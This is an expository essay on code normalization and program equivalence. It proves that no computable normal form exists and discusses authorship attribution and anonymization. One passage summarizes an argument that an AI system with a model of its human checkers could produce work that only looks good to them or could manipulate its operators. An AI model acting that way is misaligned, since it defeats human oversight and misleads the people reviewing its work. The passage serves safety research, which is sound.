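# Why no normal form makes all equivalent programs identical, and what remains of the author in normalized code

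## Background: removing the author from code, and the senses in which two programs are the same

Code normalization rewrites programs into a standard form to remove differences of style while preserving their behaviour. A formatter that gives everyone's code the same indentation is a weak normalizer. A compiler removes far more of these differences as a by-product of translating a program into instructions for a processor. A complete normal form would give any two programs with the same behaviour exactly the same text. No procedure can produce one for a general-purpose programming language, because comparing its outputs would show whether any two programs behave alike, and no algorithm can decide that.

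Normalizers in actual use stop much earlier. If two people independently solve the same task and both programs go through the same normalizer, the results will usually still differ. This remaining difference is the *residue*. Some of it is due to chance, but some may recur across everything one of the two people writes. Only this recurring part, the *attributable residue*, could identify that person.

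### Why anyone would erase the author

The established reason for removing traces of the author from code is privacy. Some people write anti-censorship software anonymously, and the code they publish can reveal who they are. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) give the example of contributors to Tor and I2P, two networks for anonymous communication, whom a repressive state might prosecute if a classifier linked them to their work.

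Attribution means identifying the author of a program from its form. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026), a survey of 47 studies, describes it as linking code to one programmer in a known set of candidates. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) sets up the problem the same way. The investigator collects programs by each candidate, converts each program into a list of measurements, and trains a classifier on those lists. Given a new program, the classifier returns a confidence for each candidate, and the investigator picks the candidate with the highest. This method always names one of the candidates, even when the real author is not among them.

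The shallowest measurements cover indentation, the placement of brackets, and vocabulary, such as a C programmer's habit of writing `int` where a colleague would write `long`. Recurring patterns of syntax are deeper. Horváth and colleagues also list structural features, such as how a programmer divides work into functions, and semantic features, such as the algorithms and data structures that appear. A formatter removes almost all the evidence from indentation but does not change the choice of algorithm.

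The other reason for erasing authors is more speculative and comes from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more work on advanced AI that doesn't model what people want, what they approve of, or how they think. Their main argument is that such models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network and people check the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to the checkers probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what checkers approve of, the design may look good because it fits that model, so their approval is weaker evidence. Mistakes in building the system would also do more damage if it models people. A flipped sign in an objective is worse when the objective concerns human preferences than when it concerns puzzles, and a system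 with a good psychological model of its operators can manipulate them more easily.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to direct a system without human models at anything useful, because turning a vague wish into a precise task normally takes some knowledge of the person wishing. Even if a machine mastered theorem proving, it would still be unclear how to get from there to a good future. They also grant that modelling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks, and that work that looks neutral can still contain information about people, since a set of abstract puzzles reflects whoever designed it.

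Some proposals would train a model only on mathematics, science and engineering. Programs would be an obvious part of the training data, but they are also human writing, full of names, comments and habits, so it is natural to consider running them through a normalizer first. Nobody seems to have published an attempt at this. Developers do filter training data, but for a different purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as a way to limit dangerous capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an experiment with medicine as the unwanted subject. It estimates that a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on filtered data would need about 7,000 times the compute to predict medical text as well as one trained on unfiltered data. This kind of filtering removes a subject but leaves the traces of authorship in the remaining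 text.

Normalization also has a limit that matters much more for AI training than for privacy. A normalizer must preserve a program's behaviour, and that behaviour can reveal a lot about people. A payroll program still encodes tax brackets and parental leave no matter how thoroughly a normalizer rewrites it. Research on normalizing code deals almost entirely with hiding which programmer wrote a program, a far smaller goal than hiding what humans are like.

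### Source text, syntax tree, intermediate code, machine code

A program passes through several forms on its way to a processor, and a normalizer can work on any of them.

Source text is everything the programmer types, including names, comments, blank lines, and the order of the functions.

A parser turns the text into an abstract syntax tree, or AST, in which each node stands for one construct of the language. A `for` loop, for example, becomes a node with branches for the loop variable, the list it runs over and the body. The tree omits layout and comments but keeps names and the programmer's choice of constructs, so a `for` loop and a `while` loop give different trees even where they do the same job.

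Most compilers then translate the tree into an intermediate representation, or IR, a simplified code that is easier to analyse and improve. Nested expressions become sequences of single operations. Loops and conditionals become blocks of instructions with jumps between them. Many differences in phrasing disappear because both versions produce the same blocks and jumps.

Machine code is the final list of instructions for a particular processor. Compiling a program to machine code normally discards its variable names. According to *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, a decompiler (a tool that rebuilds readable source from machine code) cannot recover these names, and a trained model can at best predict them from context. Python, the language of the examples below, is usually not compiled to machine code. Its standard interpreter compiles the syntax tree to a compact bytecode and executes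 that.

### Three people look for a duplicate

Suppose three people are each asked to write a function that reports whether any value occurs more than once in a list of integers. One of them compares every pair.

```python
def has_duplicate(numbers):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if numbers[i] == numbers[j]:
                return True
    return False
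```

Another sorts the list, which brings equal values together, and then compares neighbours.

```python
def has_duplicate(arr):
    arr.sort()
    for k in range(1, len(arr)):
        if arr[k-1] == arr[k]:
            return True
    return False
```

The last records the values encountered so far in a hash set, which computes where to store each value from the value itself and so can look it up without searching.

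```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    seen = set()
    for x in xs:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

The three versions differ greatly in running time and memory use. On a list of *n* numbers without duplicates, the nested-loop version makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so its time grows with *n*², but it needs almost no extra memory. The sorting version takes time proportional to *n* log *n* in the worst case, nearly all of it in the sort. The hash version does one lookup and one insertion per number, each in constant time on average, so its time grows with *n*, but it needs extra memory for up to *n* entries. Numbers deliberately chosen to make their storage positions collide can push its time back towards *n*². For a million distinct integers, the nested loops make about 500 billion comparisons, the sort makes around 20 million, and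 the hash version does a million lookups.

The programs also differ in trivial ways, such as one author naming a variable `numbers` where others write `arr` or `xs`. A normalizer that renamed variables in a fixed order would remove those differences but keep the decision to sort. That decision is an algorithm-level choice, meaning a choice of method, data structure or how to divide the work into parts, rather than of names, layout or phrasing.

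Programmers have more room for such choices in some settings than in others. Dipongkor and colleagues collected solutions from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. They expect less stylistic variation there because users often need the best data structure and algorithm to stay within limits on time and memory. With a tight time limit and long lists, the nested-loop solution would never be accepted.

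### A ladder of sameness

Whether the three functions are "the same program" depends on what "same" means. The table lists senses from finest to coarsest, and two programs that are the same in one row's sense are also the same in the sense of every row below it. The last column gives an edit to the hash version that keeps it the same program in that row's sense but not in any finer sense.

| Sense of sameness | Two programs are the same if | Example of a permitted edit |
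| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | every character matches | none |
| Identical up to renaming | the texts match after a consistent change of names | `seen` becomes `visited` throughout |
| Same AST, names aside | a parser builds the same tree from both | add a comment or a blank line |
| Same control and data flow | they perform the same operations on the same values in the same order | move `seen.add(x)` into an `else` branch |
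| Same results at the same cost | results agree, and time and memory grow at the same rate | replace the body with `return len(set(xs)) < len(xs)` |
| Input–output equivalence | they give the same result on every input, and fail to halt on the same inputs | replace the body with the nested loops |

The three solutions differ in every row but the last. The nested loops, the sort and the hash set give the same answers, but they have different trees, carry out different operations and run at different speeds. If two people had both used a hash set, their functions might have differed only in names and layout, and a simple normalizer would then have made them identical.

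Running times can be compared more or less strictly. The one-line replacement in the table always reads the whole list, while the original stops at the first duplicate. Both take the same time in the worst case, but the original is much faster on a long list that begins with 7, 7. Someone who cares only whether a program finishes in polynomial time would treat all three solutions as the same.

Most programmers would say that the three solutions use different algorithms, and a row for "same algorithm" could be added somewhere in the lower half of the table. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are essentially the same, a level between individual programs and the functions they compute. All the mergesorts that a class of students hands in belong to one algorithm, while quicksort is a different algorithm that computes the same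 function. Swapping two unrelated steps leaves the algorithm unchanged, as does splitting one loop into two when its tasks are independent. But Yanofsky says that which programs count as essentially the same is subjective, and he expects other people to draw the line elsewhere.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation on programs captures when two of them express the same algorithm. One reason is that sameness depends on purpose. A programmer working on a phone may treat two programs as different algorithms because one needs much more memory, while a programmer with a large machine may call the same difference an implementation detail. Another reason is that small changes add up. Quicksort picks one element as a pivot and splits the list around it, and a common refinement uses the median of three elements as the pivot.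 Taking five elements instead of three hardly makes a new algorithm, and neither does taking seven instead of five. But once the sample is the entire list, finding the first pivot is practically as hard as sorting the list. Each program in the chain seems to be the same algorithm as the next, yet the first and last seem different, which is impossible under an equivalence relation because it is transitive.

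*On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) is more hopeful. It uses the name "Milner's algorithmic equivalence hypothesis" for the idea that some relation does capture when two programs express the same algorithm. It defines a candidate relation, but only for programs that turn bit strings of one fixed length into bit strings of another, which are a small part of programming. For the design of normalizers, the position of Blass and colleagues seems stronger. A normalizer either merges two programs or keeps them separate, and if nothing in the programs determines which differences matter, the designer has to settle it by deciding what the output is for.

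### What counts as observable

Input–output equivalence requires decisions about which inputs are allowed and what counts as a result, although it looks like the only row of the table that requires no such decision.

The sorting version calls `arr.sort()`, which rearranges the caller's own list. Given the list 3, 1, 2, it correctly returns `False` but leaves the list as 1, 2, 3. If the numbers were customers in order of arrival, that order would be lost. All three functions return the same value, so a caller can tell this one from the other two only by looking at the list afterwards. Replacing `arr.sort()` with `arr = sorted(arr)` would remove the difference by sorting a copy, so a very small edit decides whether the programs are equivalent in the stricter sense.

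Memory raises a similar problem. In theory, a hash set can grow forever. On a real computer, a set of a billion distinct integers takes tens of gigabytes on top of the list itself, and on many machines the hash version would stop with an error. The nested loops would need no extra memory and would eventually return `False`, after about 16 years at a billion comparisons per second. Automatic program rewriting runs into milder versions of this problem. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes an attack that disguises a program's author by transforming the code. The attack checks each transformed program against the test cases of a programming competition, but the paper acknowledges that this cannot guarantee strict equivalence, because some of the library functions the attack swaps for one another differ in corner cases such as exhausted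 memory.

When comparing two programs, it is easy to overlook inputs on which one of them never halts. To illustrate semantic equivalence, Horlboge and colleagues print four C functions that compute the greatest common divisor of two integers. The plain version uses remainders, while one variant repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Given 5 and 0, the plain version returns 5, but the subtraction version keeps subtracting 0 from 5 and never halts. A test suite without a zero would miss this case. The two functions agree on positive integers, for which people usually state Euclid's method, but not on all the integers a C program could pass to them.

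Failure to halt has to count as an outcome in its own right, which is why it appears in the last row of the table. If two programs only had to agree where both return an answer, a program that loops forever on every input would count as the same as the hash version, because it never returns an answer that could differ. It would also count as the same as a function that always returns the opposite of the hash version.

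All three duplicate finders halt on every finite list, but they behave differently on some inputs. A Python `for` loop also accepts a stream that supplies numbers one at a time without end. Given a stream that begins 1, 1, 2, 3, the hash version returns `True` after two numbers. The other two functions stop with an error because a stream has neither a length nor a sort operation, and a sorting version that tried to collect the whole stream first would never return. The nested loops and the hash version can also disagree on floating-point numbers, because Python has a floating-point value, "not a number", that is unequal to itself. If a list holds the same "not a number" object twice, the nested loops find no duplicate, but the hash set finds one because it checks whether two entries are the same object before it checks whether they are equal.

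From here on, "equivalent" without qualification means input–output equivalence. For the duplicate finders, it also assumes that the input is a finite list of integers, that memory is unlimited, and that neither the final state of the list nor the running time matters. Under these assumptions the three solutions are equivalent, and a complete normal form would have to turn them into the same text. If the final state of the list also counts, the sorting version is no longer equivalent to the other two, which remain equivalent to each other. If running time counts, no two of them are equivalent. A tool that rewrites real software cannot take these assumptions for granted. For example, it may replace the in-place sort with a hash set only after establishing that no other part of the program depends on the order in which the sort leaves the list.

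## A complete normal form, and why none can be computed

Write N(p) for the text that a procedure N produces from a program p. N computes a complete normal form if it meets two conditions:

1. N(p) is equivalent to p, for every program p.
2. N(p) and N(q) are the same text whenever p and q are equivalent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Returning every program unchanged meets the first, and replacing every program with `pass` meets the second. Normalizers meet the first by definition, so the question is whether one can also meet the second.

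Objects simpler than programs often have a complete normal form that can be computed. *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited* (Fortnow and Grochow, 2009) gives the example of lists that stand for sets of numbers. Two lists contain the same numbers exactly when sorting them and removing repeats gives the same result. The sorted list without repeats is therefore a complete normal form, which the paper calls a canonical form.

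The same trick would work for programs with a suitable N. The test would run N on p and q and compare the two outputs character by character. If the outputs match, p and q are equivalent, because each program is equivalent to its own output. If they don't match, condition 2 rules out equivalence. This test would always finish and always be right, so to show that N can't exist, it is enough to show that no algorithm decides equivalence.

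### From the halting problem to equivalence

The proof starts from the halting problem: given a program M and an input w, does M ever halt on w? Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. Suppose a function `halts` did. Then somebody could write this program, which takes the text of a program as its input:

```python
def contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text):
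        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

When `contrary` is run on its own text, `halts` gives the wrong answer either way. If `halts` returns `True`, `contrary` loops forever, and if `halts` returns `False`, `contrary` returns 0 and halts.

To get from halting to equivalence, take any M and w and write two programs:

```python
def p(x):
    run(M, w)
    return 0

def q(x):
    while True:
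        pass
```

The program p ignores its input, runs M on w, and returns 0 if M halts. The program q loops forever. If M does not halt on w, p never halts on any input, so the two programs are equivalent. If M halts on w, p returns 0 on every input, so they are not equivalent.

We can write p by pasting M and w into a template, without running M. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, because we could write p and q, check whether they are equivalent, and reverse the answer. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, none decides equivalence, and no procedure computes a complete normal form.

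### Programs that always halt

It's natural to suspect that infinite loops cause all the trouble here. Useful functions mostly do halt, and a normalizer that worked only on those would still be worth having. But a small change to the construction gives two programs that halt on every input. This time x is a whole number, 0 or greater:

```python
def p(x):
    if halts_within(M, w, x):
        return 1
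    return 0

def q(x):
    return 0
```

Unlike `halts`, the function `halts_within` is easy to write. It runs M on w for x steps and reports whether M has halted by then. If M never halts on w, p returns 0 on every input, as q does. If M halts after a million steps, the two programs agree on every input from 0 to 999,999 and disagree on every larger input. So p and q are again equivalent exactly when M does not halt on w.

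Even if a normalizer meets both conditions only on programs that always halt, comparing its outputs for p and q would solve the halting problem.

An explicit time limit doesn't make equivalence decidable either. In *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory*, Ianovski, Miller and colleagues (2013) consider programs with a built-in clock, a counter that goes down at every step and stops the program at zero. They set the clock so that running time grows at most with the square of the input's length. The maximum running time on any input is therefore known in advance, but no algorithm decides whether two such programs compute the same function. Some weaker languages have decidable equivalence, but they need stronger restrictions than a time limit of this kind.

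### Rice's theorem and fingerprints

In both constructions, q is a trivial program. Perhaps recognising the programs equivalent to one particular useful function is easier? For the duplicate finder, it is not:

```python
def suspect(xs):
    answer = has_duplicate(xs)
    if halts_within(M, w, len(xs)):
        return not answer
    return answer
```

If M never halts on w, `suspect` is a correct duplicate finder. If M halts after a million steps, `suspect` is correct for every list with fewer than a million entries and wrong for all longer ones. So no algorithm can mark the three people's exercise without error, even if every submission is guaranteed to halt.

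Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, so equivalent programs either all have the property or all lack it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property unless every program has it or no program has it. "Is equivalent to the hash version" is such a property, and no algorithm can decide it because the hash version has it and an infinite loop does not. Equivalent programs can differ in whether they contain a `for` loop, so the theorem does not cover that property, and a parser can easily check it.

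A more modest goal than a normal form is a fingerprint, a number or short string that is the same for two programs exactly when they are equivalent. Fortnow and Grochow call this a complete invariant. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can compute one either, because comparing two fingerprints would decide equivalence, just as comparing two normal forms would.

Letting the fingerprint also give the same value to programs that are not equivalent hardly helps. It must still agree on equivalent programs, which makes it an invariant. By the form of Rice's theorem in Levin's *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), a computable invariant of programs must be constant, meaning that it gives every program the same value.

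Levin leaves the proof as an exercise, to be derived from a theorem by Stephen Kleene. By Kleene's theorem, any computable procedure that turns every program into some program turns at least one into an equivalent program. This holds even for a procedure that adds 1 to every program's result, because a program that never halts has no result to add 1 to.

Suppose two programs a and b had different fingerprints, and consider a procedure that replaces a program with b if its fingerprint equals that of a, and with a otherwise. By Kleene's theorem, some program p is equivalent to its replacement, so they must have the same fingerprint. But if p has the fingerprint of a, its replacement is b, which has a different fingerprint. If p has any other fingerprint, its replacement is a, and the fingerprints again differ. So no two programs can have different fingerprints.

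For normalization, this means that the `pass` procedure is typical. Any computable procedure that merges every equivalent pair of programs, as condition 2 requires, gives the same output for all programs.

If a program always halts, one can run it on a thousand fixed inputs and use the list of results as its fingerprint. Equivalent programs always get the same list, and many inequivalent ones get different lists. But the million-step example would pass any thousand tests on inputs below a million, and however many tests are added, some inequivalent programs will differ only on larger inputs.

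Conversely, a test for equivalence would give a normal form. To normalize p, one could go through all texts from the shortest upwards, in alphabetical order within each length, and output the first one equivalent to p. The search would end at p itself at the latest. According to Fortnow and Grochow, Blass and Gurevich observed in 1984 that if an equivalence relation has a computable test, fingerprint or normal form, it has all three. This may not hold when the procedures have to be fast. If every equivalence relation with a polynomial-time fingerprint also had a polynomial-time normal form, a fast randomized algorithm could factor integers.

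### How far out of reach equivalence is

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. For two programs p and q that always halt, equivalence means that p(x) = q(x) for every input x, and we can check any single x by running both programs. Logicians call a statement of this form, "for every x" followed by a checkable condition, a Π⁰₁ statement.

If the programs differ, trying inputs one by one will eventually find an input on which they differ. If they are equivalent, the search never ends. No other method can confirm every case of equivalence, because running it alongside this search would decide equivalence, which is impossible. Ianovski and colleagues show that equality of their clocked quadratic-time programs is already as hard as any Π⁰₁ equivalence relation.

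This asymmetry is a problem for normalizers, because two programs should be merged only if they are known to behave the same, and testing can only show that they differ. A normalizer therefore has to rely on some form of proof, such as a set of rewriting rules that are each known to preserve behaviour, and any such set misses some equivalences.

If programs may also loop forever, a search may fail to confirm even that two programs differ. Suppose q returns 0 on input 5, and p has been running on input 5 for a year. They may differ there, or p may be about to return 0. Equivalence therefore means that for every input x and every number of steps s, there is a number of steps t such that if either program halts on x within s steps, the other halts on x with the same result within t steps. A statement with this pattern, "for every ... there is ...", is Π⁰₂. Teutsch and Zimand (2014) note in *On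 approximate decidability of minimal programs* that deciding equality of programs is Π⁰₂-complete, which means that every other Π⁰₂ question translates into a question about whether two programs are equivalent.

A halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts on a given input, illustrates the gap between the two levels. With it, we could decide whether two always-halting programs p and q are equivalent by writing a program that searches for a difference between them and asking the oracle whether that program halts. For programs in general, we could eventually find any difference, since the oracle could settle whether each program halts on a given input, but we still couldn't decide equivalence. For example, a program that runs M on its input x and then returns 0 is equivalent to one that just returns 0 if and only if M halts on *every* input, and no algorithm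 can decide that even with the oracle.

### A pair that any given normalizer misses

The argument so far shows that every normalizer fails to merge some equivalent pair. It is also possible to construct such a pair from the normalizer itself. Let N be any normalizer, and let `zero` be the function that always returns 0. Then write:

```python
def holdout(x):
    if N(text_of(holdout)) == N(text_of(zero)):
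        return 1
    return 0
```

This program runs N on its own text and on the text of `zero`, and returns 1 if N merges them. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text without reading it from a file.

Suppose N merged the two. Then `holdout` would return 1 on every input while `zero` returns 0, so they would not be equivalent. But N preserves behaviour, so it can merge two programs only if they are equivalent. N therefore does not merge them. In that case `holdout` returns 0 on every input, which makes it equivalent to `zero`. So N fails to merge two equivalent programs, both of which always halt.

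The designer of N can repair this failure. A new normalizer N′ could output N(`zero`) wherever N outputs N(`holdout`), and otherwise copy N. It merges everything that N merges, as well as `holdout` and `zero`. But N′ has its own holdout, built from the text of N′, and so does the next version. No normalizer is the best one, because every normalizer can be strictly improved in this way.

A close relative of this result is jokingly called the full-employment theorem for compiler writers. A perfect size-optimizing compiler would turn each program into the smallest equivalent one, so it would shrink every program that never halts to the same tiny infinite loop. We could then decide whether M halts on w by compiling the first p from the halting construction and checking whether the output is that loop. No such compiler can exist, so somebody can always improve the current one.

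The holdout contains a full copy of the normalizer, and nobody would write it in ordinary work. It proves that every normalizer fails to make some equivalent programs identical, but it doesn't show how often this happens with two people's solutions to the same task.

### The shortest program

A complete normal form does exist as a mathematical function, even though no algorithm computes it. One such function maps each program to the shortest program equivalent to it, taking the alphabetically first if several are equally short. Both conditions hold, since the result is equivalent to the original and depends only on the original's behaviour. For the duplicate finders, the normal form would probably be some shortened version of `return len(set(xs)) < len(xs)`.

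Computing the shortest program is impossible because it would give a complete normal form. No algorithm can even list infinitely many shortest programs, a result that Teutsch and Zimand attribute to Manuel Blum in 1967. Suppose an algorithm could. A short program could run it until it printed a shortest program of more than a million characters, then run that program on the input the short program was given. The short program might be a few thousand characters long, yet it would be equivalent to the one with over a million, which therefore could not be the shortest.

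Proof is limited in a similar way. Chaitin, in *The Limits of Mathematics*, calls a program elegant if no smaller program has the same output, and shows that nobody can prove any particular large program elegant. *From Philosophy to Program Size* gives the exact limit for LISP. If an N-character LISP expression generates all the theorems of a formal theory, the theory can't prove the elegance of any expression longer than N + 410 characters. Otherwise, an expression of N + 410 characters could search the theorems for a proof that some longer expression is elegant, then evaluate that expression and return its value. The longer expression would then not be elegant, because a smaller one would have the same output.

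Chaitin's programs take no input and produce a value. The length of the shortest program that produces a given string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm computes that either, but an algorithm can approach it from above by running all the shorter programs in parallel and lowering its estimate whenever one of them prints the string. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, although nobody can tell when it has.

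This method fails for a program that takes inputs, because no finite run can confirm that a shorter candidate agrees with the original on every input. Teutsch and Zimand show that approaching the shortest program from above is impossible even with a halting oracle.

Even *recognising* shortest programs would take more than the oracle. Teutsch (2007), in *Noncomputable Spectral Sets*, remarks that anyone who could do so could also decide the halting problem for machines that have a halting oracle. Roughly, someone who can recognise shortest programs can use them to solve the ordinary halting problem, and so can detect any difference between two programs. To find the shortest equivalent of p, they would take all the shortest programs that come no later than p in the ordering. Exactly one of these is equivalent to p, so they would eliminate the others as differences turned up, until one remained.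 Doing the same for q and comparing the results would decide whether p and q are equivalent.

A looser goal is to compute a list of candidates that is sure to include the shortest equivalent program. Teutsch and Zimand prove that no fixed list size is enough. They also show that, in languages into which programs from any other language translate with only a constant increase in length, the list must grow at least with the square of the program's length for infinitely many programs. In at least one such language, the list must sometimes be as long, up to a constant factor, as the list of all programs up to the original, which is about the worst possible result.

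### The fastest program

Programmers care about speed, but usually no program is fastest on every input, because for any single input an equivalent program can store the answer and return it at once. A reasonable speed criterion instead compares how running times grow, ignoring constant factors and small inputs.

Even then, some functions have no fastest program. This is Blum's speed-up theorem, also from 1967. In the version Levin gives, there is a function with yes-or-no answers such that, for any program computing it in time t(x), another program computes it in time at most proportional to log t(x). That program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem still holds if the logarithm is replaced with any computable function that grows without bound, however slowly.

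The fastest program fails as a normal form for a different reason from the shortest. A shortest equivalent program always exists, although no algorithm can find it for every program, whereas Blum's function has no fastest program.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a partial way round the speed-up theorem by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness. His algorithm starts from a given program p* and does three things at once. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably compute the same function as p* within a provable time bound. Another 10% goes on calculating those bounds for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% on running whichever program currently has the best bound. For any program p with the required proof, the total time on input x is at most

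5·t(x) + d·(time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where t is the proven time bound for p, and c and d are constants that depend on p but not on x. Up to a factor of five and the two added terms, this matches the best provable program. The constant c is enormous, however, because it grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the proof takes a thousand bits, c is already greater than 10³⁰⁰.

Hutter's result doesn't supply a normal form, even ignoring the constants. The algorithm contains the text of p*, because it has to search for proofs that other programs agree with p*. Starting from the nested loops would therefore produce a different text than starting from the hash set, although the two resulting algorithms would have comparable speed on long lists.

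### A list with one program for each function

The last candidate is a language in which no two programs are equivalent, so there is no need to choose among them. In 1958, Richard Friedberg constructed a computable list in which every computable function appears exactly once, including functions that are undefined on some inputs. The list is computable in the sense that a single program, given j and x, computes the result of the j-th function on x, and runs forever if there is no result. If the positions on the list are the programs of a language, each program is the only one for its function, and therefore trivially the shortest.

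Such a list can be constructed, although it seems to contradict everything above. *Game arguments in some existence theorems of Friedberg numberings* (Imamura, 2015) presents a proof by Alexander Shen as a game. Alice has a table with one row for each ordinary program and one column for each input. She runs all the programs side by side and enters each result as it arrives, so a cell stays empty unless its program halts on that input. Bob has to fill his own table so that every row of Alice's ends up in it exactly once, and he can't erase anything.

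Bob hires an assistant for each of Alice's rows. The assistant reserves a row in Bob's table and copies Alice's row into it. Alice's row may turn out to repeat an earlier one, so the assistant counts the copies she has abandoned. If the count is k and the first k cells of Alice's row currently match the first k cells of some earlier row, she abandons her copy and starts a new one in another row of Bob's table.

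If her row really is a repeat, this goes on forever, and she never has a permanent copy. If her row differs from all the earlier ones, k eventually becomes large enough for the first k cells to include a difference from each of them. Once Alice has filled in the relevant cells, the assistant never has to move again, and her copy is permanent.

The abandoned copies are still in Bob's table and might repeat other rows. To prevent this, Bob reserves the functions that are defined on a finite, odd number of inputs. Before abandoning a copy, the assistant fills in enough extra cells to turn it into one of these odd functions that is not yet in the table. One more assistant makes sure that every odd function appears exactly once. To keep odd functions from also being copied from Alice's rows, Bob ignores one filled cell in any of her rows that currently has an odd number of them, until she fills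 in another.

Friedberg's list would be a complete normal form if an algorithm could translate ordinary programs into it. No algorithm can, because we could then decide whether two programs p and q are equivalent by translating both and checking whether they landed on the same position. In the game, the obstacle is that we can look up which row an assistant is using at any moment, but we can't tell in general whether she will have to abandon it later.

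Translating in the other direction is simple. For each j, anyone can write a Python program that computes the j-th function on Friedberg's list. A computer could therefore print an endless list of Python programs with exactly one for every computable function. This list contains every normal form, but there is no way to compute which one belongs to a given program.

Teutsch and Zimand count Friedberg's lists among the pathological programming systems. Research on shortest programs normally uses *acceptable* systems, into which an algorithm can translate programs from any other system. All ordinary programming languages are acceptable, so each has equivalent programs that no algorithm can reliably match up. There is also no single Friedberg list that everyone could settle on. Following a theorem of Marian Pour-El, Imamura also uses a game to show that there are two such lists with no computable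 translation from either one into the other.

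## What the impossibility leaves possible

No algorithm decides whether two programs are equivalent, so every normalizer leaves some equivalent programs different. This does not imply that two people's solutions to the same exercise will still differ after normalization, or that any remaining difference will show who wrote which.

The theorem implies nothing about a particular pair of programs, such as two students' homework. Every normalizer fails to merge some equivalent pair, but some normalizer can merge any given pair. For equivalent programs p and q, one such normalizer outputs p when it receives q and returns every other program unchanged. It qualifies as a normalizer because it always halts and preserves behaviour, and it merges p and q.

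A difference between two programs also doesn't by itself identify an author, since only choices that recur across one person's work can do that. Computability theory can't settle whether programmers repeat their choices in this way.

### A table for any finite collection

The trick for one pair extends to any finite collection of programs, such as all the Python files on a code-hosting site today. The files fall into groups of equivalent programs, and a table can map every file to one chosen representative of its group. A procedure that looks programs up in this table, and returns any program outside it unchanged, is a normalizer. It meets both conditions for a complete normal form on the collection.

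A correct table exists for every finite collection of programs, but no algorithm can produce it for every collection. Such an algorithm could decide whether any two programs are equivalent by producing the table for that pair, and program equivalence is undecidable.

A table can exist even if nobody knows what is in it. The survey article *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) includes a short function that checks whether a given number is the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is such a sum. On those inputs, the function is equivalent to one that always returns `True` if and only if the conjecture holds. A table for these two functions either merges them or keeps them apart. Both possible tables are a few lines long and one of them is correct, but nobody can know which without settling the conjecture.

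If the axioms of set theory are consistent, some programs are equivalent even though those axioms can't be used to prove it. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in the axioms and halt if it finds one, while another loops forever. The two are equivalent exactly when the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

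### The duplicate finders have a short proof

Programming exercises seldom conceal a famous conjecture. The equivalence of the three duplicate finders takes one paragraph to prove.

The nested loops compare every pair of positions, so they return `True` exactly when two positions hold equal numbers. In the hash version, `seen` always contains exactly the numbers before the current one, so it returns `True` exactly when some number equals an earlier one, which is the same condition. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so the sorted list contains a repeat exactly when the original does. Any numbers between two equal numbers in the sorted list must equal them too, so comparing neighbours finds the repeat.

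Somebody could build this proof into a normalizer as a rule that replaces the nested loops or the sort with the hash version wherever running time and the final order of the list don't matter. In practice, the three solutions remain different after normalization because nobody has given the normalizer such a rule, not because of undecidability. Its designers may not want one. Compiler writers, for example, mostly leave the choice of algorithm to the programmer.

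Each rule of this kind handles one exercise, and a library of them would never be complete. Only testing could show how much real-world code such a library could merge.

### Regular expressions

Instead of collecting rules, one can restrict the language until a single algorithm normalizes every program in it.

Regular expressions are a notation for patterns in text. A dot stands for any letter, a star for any number of repetitions, and a vertical bar for "or". Suppose a list can contain only the letters a and b, and the task is to write a pattern that matches the lists with a duplicate. One person looks for two a's or two b's anywhere:

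`.*a.*a.*|.*b.*b.*`

Another goes by the first two letters. If they are equal, there is a duplicate already, and if they differ, any third letter must repeat one of them:

`(aa|bb).*|(ab|ba)..*`

An algorithm can turn any regular expression into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the text once, changes state according to each letter, and accepts or rejects based on its final state. The pattern that looks for two equal letters anywhere leads naturally to nine states, which count the a's and the b's up to two each. The other pattern leads to six: nothing read yet, "a", "b", "ab", "ba", and duplicate found.

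The minimization algorithm first divides an automaton's states into accepting and rejecting groups. Whenever the same letter takes two members of a group into different groups, it separates them. When no more splits are possible, it merges the states still in the same group. In the six-state automaton, "ab" and "ba" merge, because both reject and any further letter takes both to "duplicate found". In the nine-state automaton, the five accepting states merge. Both automata end up with the same five states and the same moves between them. Numbering the states in the order a fixed search reaches them makes the two descriptions identical character for character.

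This works for all regular expressions, but the result can be enormous. An automaton that detects duplicate letters needs one state for each set of letters that could have occurred so far, plus one for "duplicate found". With *k* possible letters, that makes 2ᵏ + 1 states, or five for two letters and about 18 quintillion for 64, although a regular expression for 64 letters would fit in a short paragraph. Regular expressions also can't describe tasks that need unbounded memory, such as finding duplicates among arbitrary integers or even checking that the brackets in a text balance.

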